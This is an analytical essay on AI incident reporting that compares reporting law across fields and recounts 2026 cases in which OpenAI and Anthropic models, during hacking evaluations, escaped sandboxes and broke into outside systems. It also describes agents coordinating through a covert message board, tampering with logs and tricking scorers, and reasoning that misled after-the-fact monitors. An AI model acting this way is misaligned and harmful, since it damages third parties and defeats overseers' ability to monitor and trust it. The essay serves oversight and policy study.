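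People now also apply the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to almost any bad habit, including nurses skipping hand-washing. The engineers Vaughan studied investigated each anomaly and recorded why they accepted it, whereas a nurse who skips hand-washing breaks a rule she knows about without any such investigation. Better analysis might have helped NASA but would do little to improve hand-washing. The GM case fits only partly, because staff treated the stalls as a non-safety matter from the beginning rather than gradually coming to accept a danger. The problem had become familiar by 2009, when an engineer working on the key wrote that it had existed "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea".

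Hindsight is a further difficulty, because researchers study the anomalies that ended in disaster and seldom the far larger number that people tolerated without harm. A dozen harmless recorder crashes are some evidence that the next one will be harmless, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether anyone checked the cause each time. If the team found a full disk in three cases and assumed one in the other nine, it has only three pieces of evidence, because the other nine crashes could have had any cause.

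### How technical staff see the regulator

Even an employee who is uneasy about an anomaly may not think of a regulator as somebody who ought to hear about it. Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, studied how people at different levels of an organisation regard the officials who oversee their work. They combined three projects carried out between 2001 and 2010:

- a Canadian steel and car-parts factory, where Gray worked on the production line for five months (210 people)
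- interviews with truck drivers at three American truck stops (158 people)
- university laboratories, with six years of fieldwork at one university and interviews at others (281 people)

People saw the regulator as a threat, an ally or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their independence and how often they met officials. Factory workers and laboratory technicians, who rarely met officials, mostly saw the regulator as a threat to their employer or their job. Professors, who had high expertise and independence, saw it as an obstacle to their research. Safety officers, who dealt with regulators regularly, saw it as an ally. Frontline staff often knew very little about regulators beyond workplace gossip.

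On the day of an outside visit, the factory's machines suddenly had their safety guards on and the floors were clean, but by the next day the guards were off again. One worker had signed forms saying he had received safety training when he hadn't, because he did not want to be the reason 450 people lost their jobs. He knew what he was hiding, so his case is one of concealment.

If the pattern carries over to AI, which is a guess, a senior researcher at a frontier developer would, like the professors, see a report to the state as an interruption by people who do not understand the work. The compliance team would resemble the safety officers. Gray and Silbey did not choose their sites at random, and they offer the link between these attitudes and actual compliance as a hypothesis. Attitudes to regulators also matter only if somebody thinks of the regulator, and the engineer on run 212 never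 did.

Their argument about status applies more directly. Drawing partly on Vaughan's work, they note that people low in a hierarchy often have critical information but cannot persuade those above them that it is credible or relevant. The manager who objected to the Cobalt's switch failed to persuade his superiors even though he was fairly senior. In *Safe science through relational regulation*, a related study of laboratories, Huising and Silbey (2011) describe how front-line managers responsible for compliance can help by building relationships across the organisation, which keeps its daily work "close to compliant". Someone in that position at an AI company would know both the engineers who read the logs and the lawyers who read the statute.

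### Privacy as a security setting

Software developers resemble AI engineers more closely than steelworkers do, and they have had legal duties under privacy law for years. Hadar, Hasson and colleagues interviewed 27 developers for *Privacy by designers* (2018) and found that they thought about privacy in terms of data security. To them, a privacy problem mostly meant an outsider breaking in, and the remedy was encryption or access control. That leaves out much of what privacy law covers, such as whether the company should have collected the data at all. A developer who thinks this way could find that her product keeps users' locations for years and see nothing wrong, because the database is well protected.

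Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2019), interviewed six senior engineers in depth. Many of them did not regard privacy as their responsibility and found dealing with lawyers frustrating. Six interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the engineers were experienced and their design choices affected privacy.

Both studies describe people who knew that privacy law existed and had heard of their duties, but who turned those duties into a technical task they already knew how to do or assumed that the legal department would handle them. An AI engineer could do the same with a duty to report a model's deceptive behaviour. She might assume it belongs to the alignment team, which studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, or reduce it to tightening a setting in the sandbox, the closed environment where the model runs.

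### What the usual labels leave out

AI developers have their own equivalents of "customer convenience". For example, "reward hacking" is the standard term for when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Each label below can be accurate and still direct the work away from the question that matters for reporting.

| Label | What staff usually do next | Question that may go unasked |
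|---|---|---|
| Bug | Repair the software and close the ticket | Did the model cause the fault? |
| Failed run | Discard the result and repeat the run | What had the model done before the run failed? |
| Reward hacking | Correct the scoring | Did the model also deceive its developer or disable a check? |
| Misconfiguration | Correct the setting | What did the model do with the access it was given by mistake? |

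"Misconfiguration" is perhaps the most misleading term, because it attributes the cause to a human. If an engineer leaves a sandbox open to the internet, the open connection is her mistake, but anything the model then does outside the sandbox is a separate event. A ticket that records only the mistake will go to the infrastructure team, who will close the connection and consider the matter finished.

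As at GM, another team may hold the missing fact. The engineer on run 212 knows that the recorder stopped, and a colleague in security may know that the model had permission to stop processes on that machine. Together these facts suggest an explanation other than a full disk, but the security team has no reason to read a ticket marked "logging bug". If someone then removes the permission during routine maintenance without recording why, the gaps will stop, and an investigator a year later will have trouble seeing that anything changed, as GM's engineers did with the switch.

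Treating every bug as a possible reportable event would soon exhaust everyone. Labels like "bug" are usually right, which is why people use them.

### When the law treats the company as knowing

A company could escape its duties indefinitely if the law counted only what its senior managers understood. Many reporting rules therefore use imputed knowledge, which means the law treats the company as knowing something if an employee knew it or should have. Three existing rules do this in different ways.

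American makers and sellers of consumer products must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Under its regulations (16 CFR 1115.11 and 1115.14), a company is treated as having information once that information reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to understand its significance. The regulations normally allow five days for the information to reach the person responsible for reporting, ten days to investigate and 24 hours to report, not counting weekends and holidays. The company is also treated as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care.

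The US rule on health data breaches, made under the health privacy law HIPAA, is stricter about whose knowledge counts. A hospital or insurer is treated as having discovered a breach on the first day that anyone in its workforce, other than the person who committed it, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The organisation must then notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. That period starts when the incident becomes known, even if nobody has yet decided that it is legally a breach.

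The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming "aware" of it. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The authorities allow a short investigation first, but they expect the company to have systems that detect breaches and alert the right people.

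Suppose each of these rules covered run 212 and the dates were the same as before. The engineer's colleague finds the second log on Monday 13 April, and the safety team understands it on 27 April.

| Rule | Whose knowledge counts | Latest date to report |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | An employee who could be expected to see the significance | 5 May, if the colleague is such an employee |
| Health data | Any member of the workforce | 12 June |
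| GDPR | The company, once reasonably certain | 30 April, if certainty came on 27 April |

The health rule's reporting period starts first, but it is so long that its deadline falls last. A regulator could argue for earlier deadlines under all three rules by claiming that a careful company would have looked into the gap in March.

If the colleague is too junior to be expected to understand the log, his knowledge of it may not start the reporting period under the consumer-product rule. Taken alone, that test would give companies a reason not to train their engineers, since training adds to the number of people whose knowledge counts. The due-care provision removes most of this advantage. The health rule avoids the problem by counting everyone's knowledge, and HIPAA also requires organisations to train their workforce in the relevant procedures.

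Twitter missed a GDPR reporting deadline even though some of its staff already knew about the breach. In December 2018 someone reported through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, that a fault in its Android app could make protected tweets public. The security team decided that this was not a security issue but might be a data protection one, and on 3 January the lawyers decided to treat it as an incident. Staff then forgot to add the data protection officer to the ticket. Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible for the data, did not hear about the breach until 7 January and notified the regulator the next day. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the company €450,000 in 2020, finding that it should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest.

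The Commission therefore treated the company as knowing what its American parent's lawyers had understood, and did not need to decide whether Twitter was aware from the day the bug report arrived. Everyone in the chain acted fairly sensibly, but an omission on a ticket delayed the report.

Like the deadline in Illinois's AI law, imputed knowledge gives the colleague's employer a reason to pay somebody to read such tickets, though it does not help the colleague understand the second log. The incentive works only if managers think an outsider might find the ticket, and if the likely penalty is large enough for them to care.

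The rules that come with practical duties, such as training, are more likely to improve recognition. The GDPR, for example, requires companies to document every personal data breach, including those they need not report, so that the regulator can check their decisions. But an event enters that record only if somebody calls it a breach, so a ticket labelled "bug" would not be in it.

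## The 2026 AI test breaches and how long they went unnoticed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The evidence had been in the companies' own records, in one case for at least six months. Both companies then published dated accounts of what their staff had seen and how they had understood it, so these cases show in unusual detail how AI developers recognise serious events or fail to. California considers the OpenAI breach not reportable, so it doesn't count as a missed report.

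OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests in sandboxes that were supposed to have no open internet connection. They had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. At OpenAI, the models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, and found a way around the internet restriction. At Anthropic, nobody had closed the connection, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. The models then attacked real organisations while trying to complete the exercise.

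| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of three other Anthropic incidents takes place, and nobody notices |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
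| 5 July | OpenAI's responders find that an internal service has been taken over, and rebuild it |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own agents and says so publicly the next day |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches 141,006 evaluation runs and finds three incidents |
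| 30 July | Anthropic discloses them and describes them as closer to operational failures |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and calls the models' behaviour misaligned |

### Three warnings at OpenAI

People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 12 May, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The first note asked for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

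On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit software flaws. They correctly worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity may have looked like part of the test, because an evaluation of hacking is bound to produce signs of hacking.

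The agents' heavy traffic knocked the package service offline late on 4 July. The next day responders found unauthorised accounts and signs that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They shut it down, rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. This was a sound response to a break-in, but it did not address why the agents had tried to get out or whether they would try again. By 8 July they had a new message board and were back on the internet.

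The leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. As with GM's ignition switch, the people making the decision lacked some relevant facts that others in the company had.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself. The day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to files that the agents had stored outside the company, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced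 two of the credentials because of the breach. OpenAI might have made the connection without Hugging Face's public statement, since its own tools raised the alert, but the break-in had ended six days earlier.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But people had already read an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, so another alert would have helped only if they had interpreted it differently.

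Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also explains that agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". That explanation is plausible for a message board that no one had planned for, but less convincing for the internet access, which broke an explicit restriction. OpenAI's staff could also recognise an escape in other circumstances. According to KQED, the company disclosed on 20 July that it had paused another unreleased model after the model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

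The decision on 27 June to let the run continue may look worse in hindsight than it was. It was reasonable if the on-call staff had seen dozens of similar alerts that came to nothing, but judging that would require a count of the harmless alerts.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, on 23 July, the company began reviewing 141,006 runs in which the model could have reached the internet. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. Some of the evidence had been in the logs since April.

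Much of that evidence was in plain English. In one incident, which spanned four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In every run, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Early in that run, it wrote in its reasoning that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". An engineer who read that sentence would have had good reason to check whether the run was connected to the internet.

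But occasional spot checks would probably not have turned up that sentence. The three incidents took up six runs, or about one in 23,500, and each of the six recorded at least ten hours of work by the model. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of opening at least one of the six. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

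The victims did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could initially reach had not detected anything. The repository's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it, but Anthropic learned of the episode only from its own review.

That review also missed the January break-in, because the AI agents Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which the model had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR, which was going to investigate the other incidents. The first search therefore found at most three of the four incidents, although a much wider scan afterwards found no others as severe.

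No one at Anthropic or Irregular interrupted the January run. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model gained administrator access to a third party's system and read personal information about one person. It stopped only when it used up its computing budget.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) It had told the models that they had no internet access, and it reasoned that they believed this and mistook real systems for part of the simulation. On that view, the people who had left the connection open were mainly at fault. The news site Axios corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, by adding an editor's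 note that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their testing environment.

Some facts in the July post already fit this description poorly. For example, Opus 4.7 continued its attacks after identifying the target as real. But Anthropic published the post six days after finding the incidents, and relied largely on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

Over the following weeks its researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the rest of the run, and these copies were much more likely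 to read it as coming from a real system.

In September Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned because the models had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. The company added that in July it should not have taken Claude's account of its beliefs at face value.

The January incident does not fit the original explanation. SecurityWeek reports that the model never described its surroundings as a simulation in its recorded reasoning. In 87% of that reasoning, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise, and it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. Anthropic is still less worried about this case than about the others, mainly because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task.

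A written explanation in a log can mislead both people and automated monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts and found that those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had accepted much the same explanation in July. The model's false message about a full disk in run 212 would mislead a reader in the same way.

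The change of diagnosis could matter legally because SB 53's deception category, the only one that doesn't require harm, depends on what the model did to its developer. The term "misalignment" gives a lawyer reason to ask whether the model deceived anyone, while "operational failure" gives little reason to ask because it suggests a human mistake.

For Anthropic's incidents the answer is probably still no. The company found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, and the models used a connection that was already open, so they had little to subvert. The evidence closest to deception again concerns Mythos 5. Analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

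California's 15-day reporting period ended on 8 August, counting from 24 July, when Anthropic identified the three incidents. The new diagnosis in the September analysis appeared a month later. If that analysis had found deception, the finding would have come too late for a report on the original timetable.

### Applying California's deception category to OpenAI

The OpenAI case comes closer to the deception category, because its agents did get round controls. Arnold and Llerena applied the category to it in July, when little was public. In August, OpenAI published its technical report, and three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their report drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices and covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. The table adds the August evidence to Arnold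 and Llerena's arguments and treats deception and subversion as separate elements.

| Element | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents tried to pass the evaluation with stolen answers, to trick the scorer and to tamper with logs | Agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got round network restrictions and took over an internal service | Breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deception, and the known trickery was aimed at the scorer |
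| The setting was not an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | ExploitGym tests hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment | OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had switched off safeguards |
| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a company without human direction | Nobody was hurt, and the financial harm was limited |

The evidence on deception changed the most. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, wrote that agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked together for days on tricking the scorer into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs as part of that effort. This looks much more like deception than breaking through a barrier does.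 A lawyer could still object that a scorer is not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", but it probably can be, since the developer uses the score to decide what safeguards a model needs.

The statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than press accounts suggest. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion, because ExploitGym was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company.

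The last and hardest element is catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct in the statutory definition. But Arnold and Llerena think this breach fell far short of the scale of harm that the definition requires.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said that capable agents can now take dangerous actions without human direction. But it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The breach is therefore stronger evidence about a model running without safeguards than about the products OpenAI sells. SB 53 also covers in-house models, so evidence about models without safeguards should count too.

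California decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He spoke 16 days before the two detailed reports came out. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI developers to report every security breach. That is true, but it does not address the evidence of deception.

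Given the evidence available by the end of August, a cautious developer could have filed a report, but a developer could also have made a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk for not filing. The state lost little by not receiving a report in this case because OpenAI had already gone public and, according to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But a developer that preferred to say nothing could rely on the same reading of the law.

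If the category did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. If that was on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face, the report would have been due 15 days later, on 4 August. If it was on 27 June, when responders identified the message board, the report would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

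### Noticing, interpretation and the scope of the rule

Anthropic's main failure was not noticing the breaches. The transcripts existed and some were explicit, but apparently nobody read them to check for breaches. The company's mistake about the models' behaviour came later and did not cause the delay.

At OpenAI, people and monitoring tools did notice. On 27 June the staff who read the alert let the run continue, and on 5 July the responders treated the takeover as a security problem to fix. Escalation also failed, because what the May team and the June responders knew about the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it. More log review might have helped Anthropic notice months sooner, but at OpenAI it might only have produced more alerts for people who had already seen one and let the run continue.

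Acting on the June alert could have prevented harm. But stopping one evaluation might not have been enough, because the agents that later attacked Hugging Face came from several runs.

Neither improvement would have led to a mandatory report, at least as California reads its law. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either. Even if OpenAI's staff had understood everything on the first day, its lawyers could still have concluded there was nothing to file.

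It is harder to establish whether anyone at OpenAI held back information before July. The company says the delay occurred because its leaders did not know about the message board, which would make it a failure of recognition. But the outside researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effectively it had investigated the problem, and their report starts a month after the internal team first saw something. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when is "an open question". Reuters has since linked the company to another previously undisclosed incident, in May, in which agents took over a German website. The attorneys general of California and Alabama are investigating the Hugging Face breach and may be able to get internal messages that the researchers did not examine.

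### The cases that are missing

Other developers and testers have had similar incidents. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Sabin. Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's cybersecurity testing. Because an outside tester reported this behaviour, disclosure did not depend on the developer searching its own logs.

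METR (2026), in *Update on Security at METR*, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR has also documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, including escapes from tests and invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

These numbers don't measure how often such events happen or what share of them companies recognise, because the detailed accounts come from two companies that chose to publish them. The recorded delays of weeks and months probably also understate how long such events typically go unnoticed, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

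The known breaches were also easier to find than a near miss would be, because they affected real organisations and left traces of internet access that Anthropic could search for. Its first search covered only cybersecurity evaluations, and the wider scan started from signs such as public internet addresses. Neither search would have found Run 212, an ordinary coding test with a gap in its log.

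## Writing triggers that engineers can observe

Nobody had told the engineer on run 212 that she should pass on a stopped recorder. Her company could have told her in one sentence, provided the sentence described something she would see on her screen. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" does not. For the person who first meets the evidence, a good reporting trigger passes four tests:

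1. The person present can observe it. An engineer can see that a recorder stopped, but not that a stranger in another city was hurt.
2. She can observe it at the time, without waiting for the result of an investigation.
3. She can observe it with data she has. Network records may show that a model reached the internet, but they don't help an engineer who has no access to them.
4. She can recognise it without reaching a legal conclusion. "The recorder stopped" is a fact, while "the model subverted our monitoring" is a conclusion.

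These tests apply to the first flag, when someone suspects that an event might be reportable. The lawyers who later decide whether it is reportable have more time and facts, so they can work with harder concepts. Gomez and colleagues argue that, in a reporting system as a whole, triggers depend on definitions and definitions depend on data, so rewording a trigger achieves little if nobody has the data it needs.

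### Harm, numbers and short lists

The EU AI Act's trigger is confirmed harm, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. This excludes trivial events, but the harm usually happens outside the developer's systems, often much later, and somebody has to show that the AI led to it. The condition on fundamental rights is the hardest to apply. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company's staff would first have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in the company's own data.

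Numerical thresholds remove some of this judgement. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks and other financial firms report major computer failures, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. As Gomez and colleagues summarise them, they include:

- more than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
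- effects in at least two EU countries
- a financial impact above €100,000

Someone in a bank's operations room can count the affected clients without a lawyer, although the duration and cost become clear only as the failure goes on. Numerical thresholds suit events that vary in size, but a stopped recorder affects no clients. A threshold can also be too high to be useful. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, which SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion would exclude. One bill in Congress would use lower figures of at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. The bill would also cover some behaviour that harms nobody, such as a model's attempt to hide its capabilities.

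Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, governments must always report even a single case of a short list of diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. The laboratory that identifies the virus doesn't have to predict whether it will spread.

Listing smallpox as a reportable disease works because a laboratory can test for it. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI, consisting of help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. A security engineer can recognise a theft of weights much as a laboratory recognises a virus, but there is no equivalent test for loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed federal framework, and compares the framework with a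 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, the United States still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

### What pilots, mechanics and controllers report

European aviation law is much more specific about what each person should look for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* groups reportable occurrences by the activity in which people usually come across them. As adopted, it had 73 items for flight operations, 18 for maintenance and 28 for air traffic control. It also had lists for manufacturers, airports, ground handlers, gliders and balloons.

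| Who | Examples of what they must report |
|---|---|
| Pilots | Any rejected take-off; a hard landing; a stall warning; a bird strike; any use of the crew's oxygen |
| Mechanics | Serious cracks or corrosion; a wrongly assembled part that turns up during an unrelated inspection; parts of unknown origin |
| Air traffic controllers | Two aircraft closer together than the prescribed minimum; confusion over call signs; a failure of radio or surveillance |
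| Ground staff | A significant fuel spill; the wrong type of fuel; passengers left unsupervised near the aircraft |

A pilot who abandons a take-off doesn't have to decide whether anyone was in danger, because every rejected take-off is reportable. The Commission says that it arranged the items this way to make reporting easier, but that staff must still report an item they come across during another activity.

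One reporting requirement for mechanics closely matches run 212. They must report a significant malfunction or a "recurrent recording quality issue affecting a flight recorder system", whatever caused it. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the earlier crashes of the engineer's recorder would probably have been reportable before run 212.

The aviation list still requires some judgement. Nine of the 73 flight items apply only if the event endangered, or could have endangered, the aircraft or a person, and words like "serious" and "significant" appear throughout. But aviation workers learn to make these judgements as part of their trade. A mechanic's training, for example, covers what serious corrosion looks like. The pilots' list also includes "loss of control" without defining it. Pilots know what that means in an aircraft, but AI engineers have no shared understanding of what it means for a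 model.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), under which the Commission issued the list, specifies which individual aviation workers must report. The AI laws instead place the duty on the developer and leave the developer to decide what its engineers should do.

### The general clause

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* ties one of its deadlines to a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, rather than to a list of events. This wording can cover events that its drafters never imagined, but an engineer can't apply it unless she knows what legally counts as a critical safety incident. The standard may also be unclear, since paediatricians disagreed widely about the similar phrase "reasonable suspicion".

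The table rates each kind of trigger on the four tests. The ratings are a matter of interpretation.

| Trigger | Can the person present observe it? | At the time? | With data they have? | Without a legal conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harm (EU AI Act) | Rarely | Often only later | Rarely | No |
| Numerical thresholds (DORA) | Yes, for operations staff | Partly | Yes, if their systems count clients | Mostly |
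| Diseases always notified (WHO) | Yes, for the laboratory | Once the result arrives | Yes | Yes |
| List by activity (EU aviation) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Reasonable belief (New York) | Depends on the facts | Depends on when the facts emerge | Depends on who holds them | No |

The aviation list and the WHO's list work best for the person at work, though the WHO's covers far fewer events. But the Commission was able to group the aviation items "according to experience", and AI developers have much less experience to draw on.

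### A stress test of escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues examined how the choice of criteria affects which incidents get through. They wanted to know when a government should involve other countries, which is a later decision than an engineer's first flag. From 27 candidates that they found in AI rules, incident databases and other fields, they settled on eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

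1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did the incident involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
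7. Did it do irreversible harm that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness others may share?

The possible outcomes are escalating the incident, alerting other countries, or discarding it. Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code; mass production of non-consensual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
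| Alert (2) | A database that a platform for AI agents left exposed; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting in Gaza; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which the AI's role was clear. The decisions to escalate the deepfakes and the psychological harm are less well supported. Both passed the severity test once the assessors treated each as a cluster, but neither reached the required level in any single category of harm when the assessors used the scale's numerical descriptions.

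The school shooting shows a limit of the first criterion. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations, but the framework excludes the case because the AI did not contribute to the shooting. The criterion would also be a poor starting point for run 212, because nobody had established whether the AI caused the gap. Gomez and colleagues allow for different levels of confidence about the cause. This helps an assessor who already suspects the model, but it doesn't help an engineer who blames the disk.

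They also compared their criteria with existing law, mainly the EU AI Act and SB 53, and identified four drafting patterns that lead to missed incidents:

- **Waiting for harm.** The rule requires confirmed harm even for risks that people can see earlier. Gomez and colleagues would drop this condition where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm.
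- **Assessing each incident alone.** At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each might score two or three on a five-point scale of severity, while millions together score four or five. DORA, by contrast, makes firms add up incidents that share a root cause.
- **Using legal thresholds that nobody can test.** The EU's condition on fundamental rights is the main example.
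- **Assuming that every incident is a separate event.** By OpenAI's own figures, about 500,000 people a week who use ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That has no start date to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies measure such harms continuously and report an abnormal rise, as financial firms do with fraud losses.

Gomez and colleagues walked through each incident, asking whether their criteria would have triggered escalation, at which point and on what evidence, and then changed some of the facts. They were testing their own framework and made the judgement calls themselves. No working engineers took part, and the incidents were already public, so somebody had noticed every one. The exercise is useful evidence of which events a rule covers, but it does not show whether a person reading a log would recognise one. Gomez and colleagues recommend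 tabletop exercises with a wider range of participants, which would come closer to testing that.

### SB 53's deception category as six questions

In a shorter account of the same project, Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest choosing measurable stand-ins for legal thresholds before an incident happens. California's deception category, which requires no harm, is a good candidate. The version below is an illustration that nobody has tested. Someone running an evaluation would answer six questions about each run:

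1. Did the model reach, or try to reach, any system that the test plan does not list?
2. Did it use a password, account or permission that nobody had given it for this task?
3. Did any recorder, monitor or access control stop, restart or lose data, whatever the likely cause?
4. Did the model alter a log or the scoring software, or leave files or messages where another run could find them?
5. Does anything the model wrote, including an error message, conflict with the logs?
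6. According to the test plan, was the purpose of the test to provoke this behaviour?

If the answer to any of questions 1 to 5 is "yes" or "I can't tell", the engineer sends the run to a named reviewer by the end of the next working day. The engineer includes the answer to question 6, but that answer never cancels the flag.

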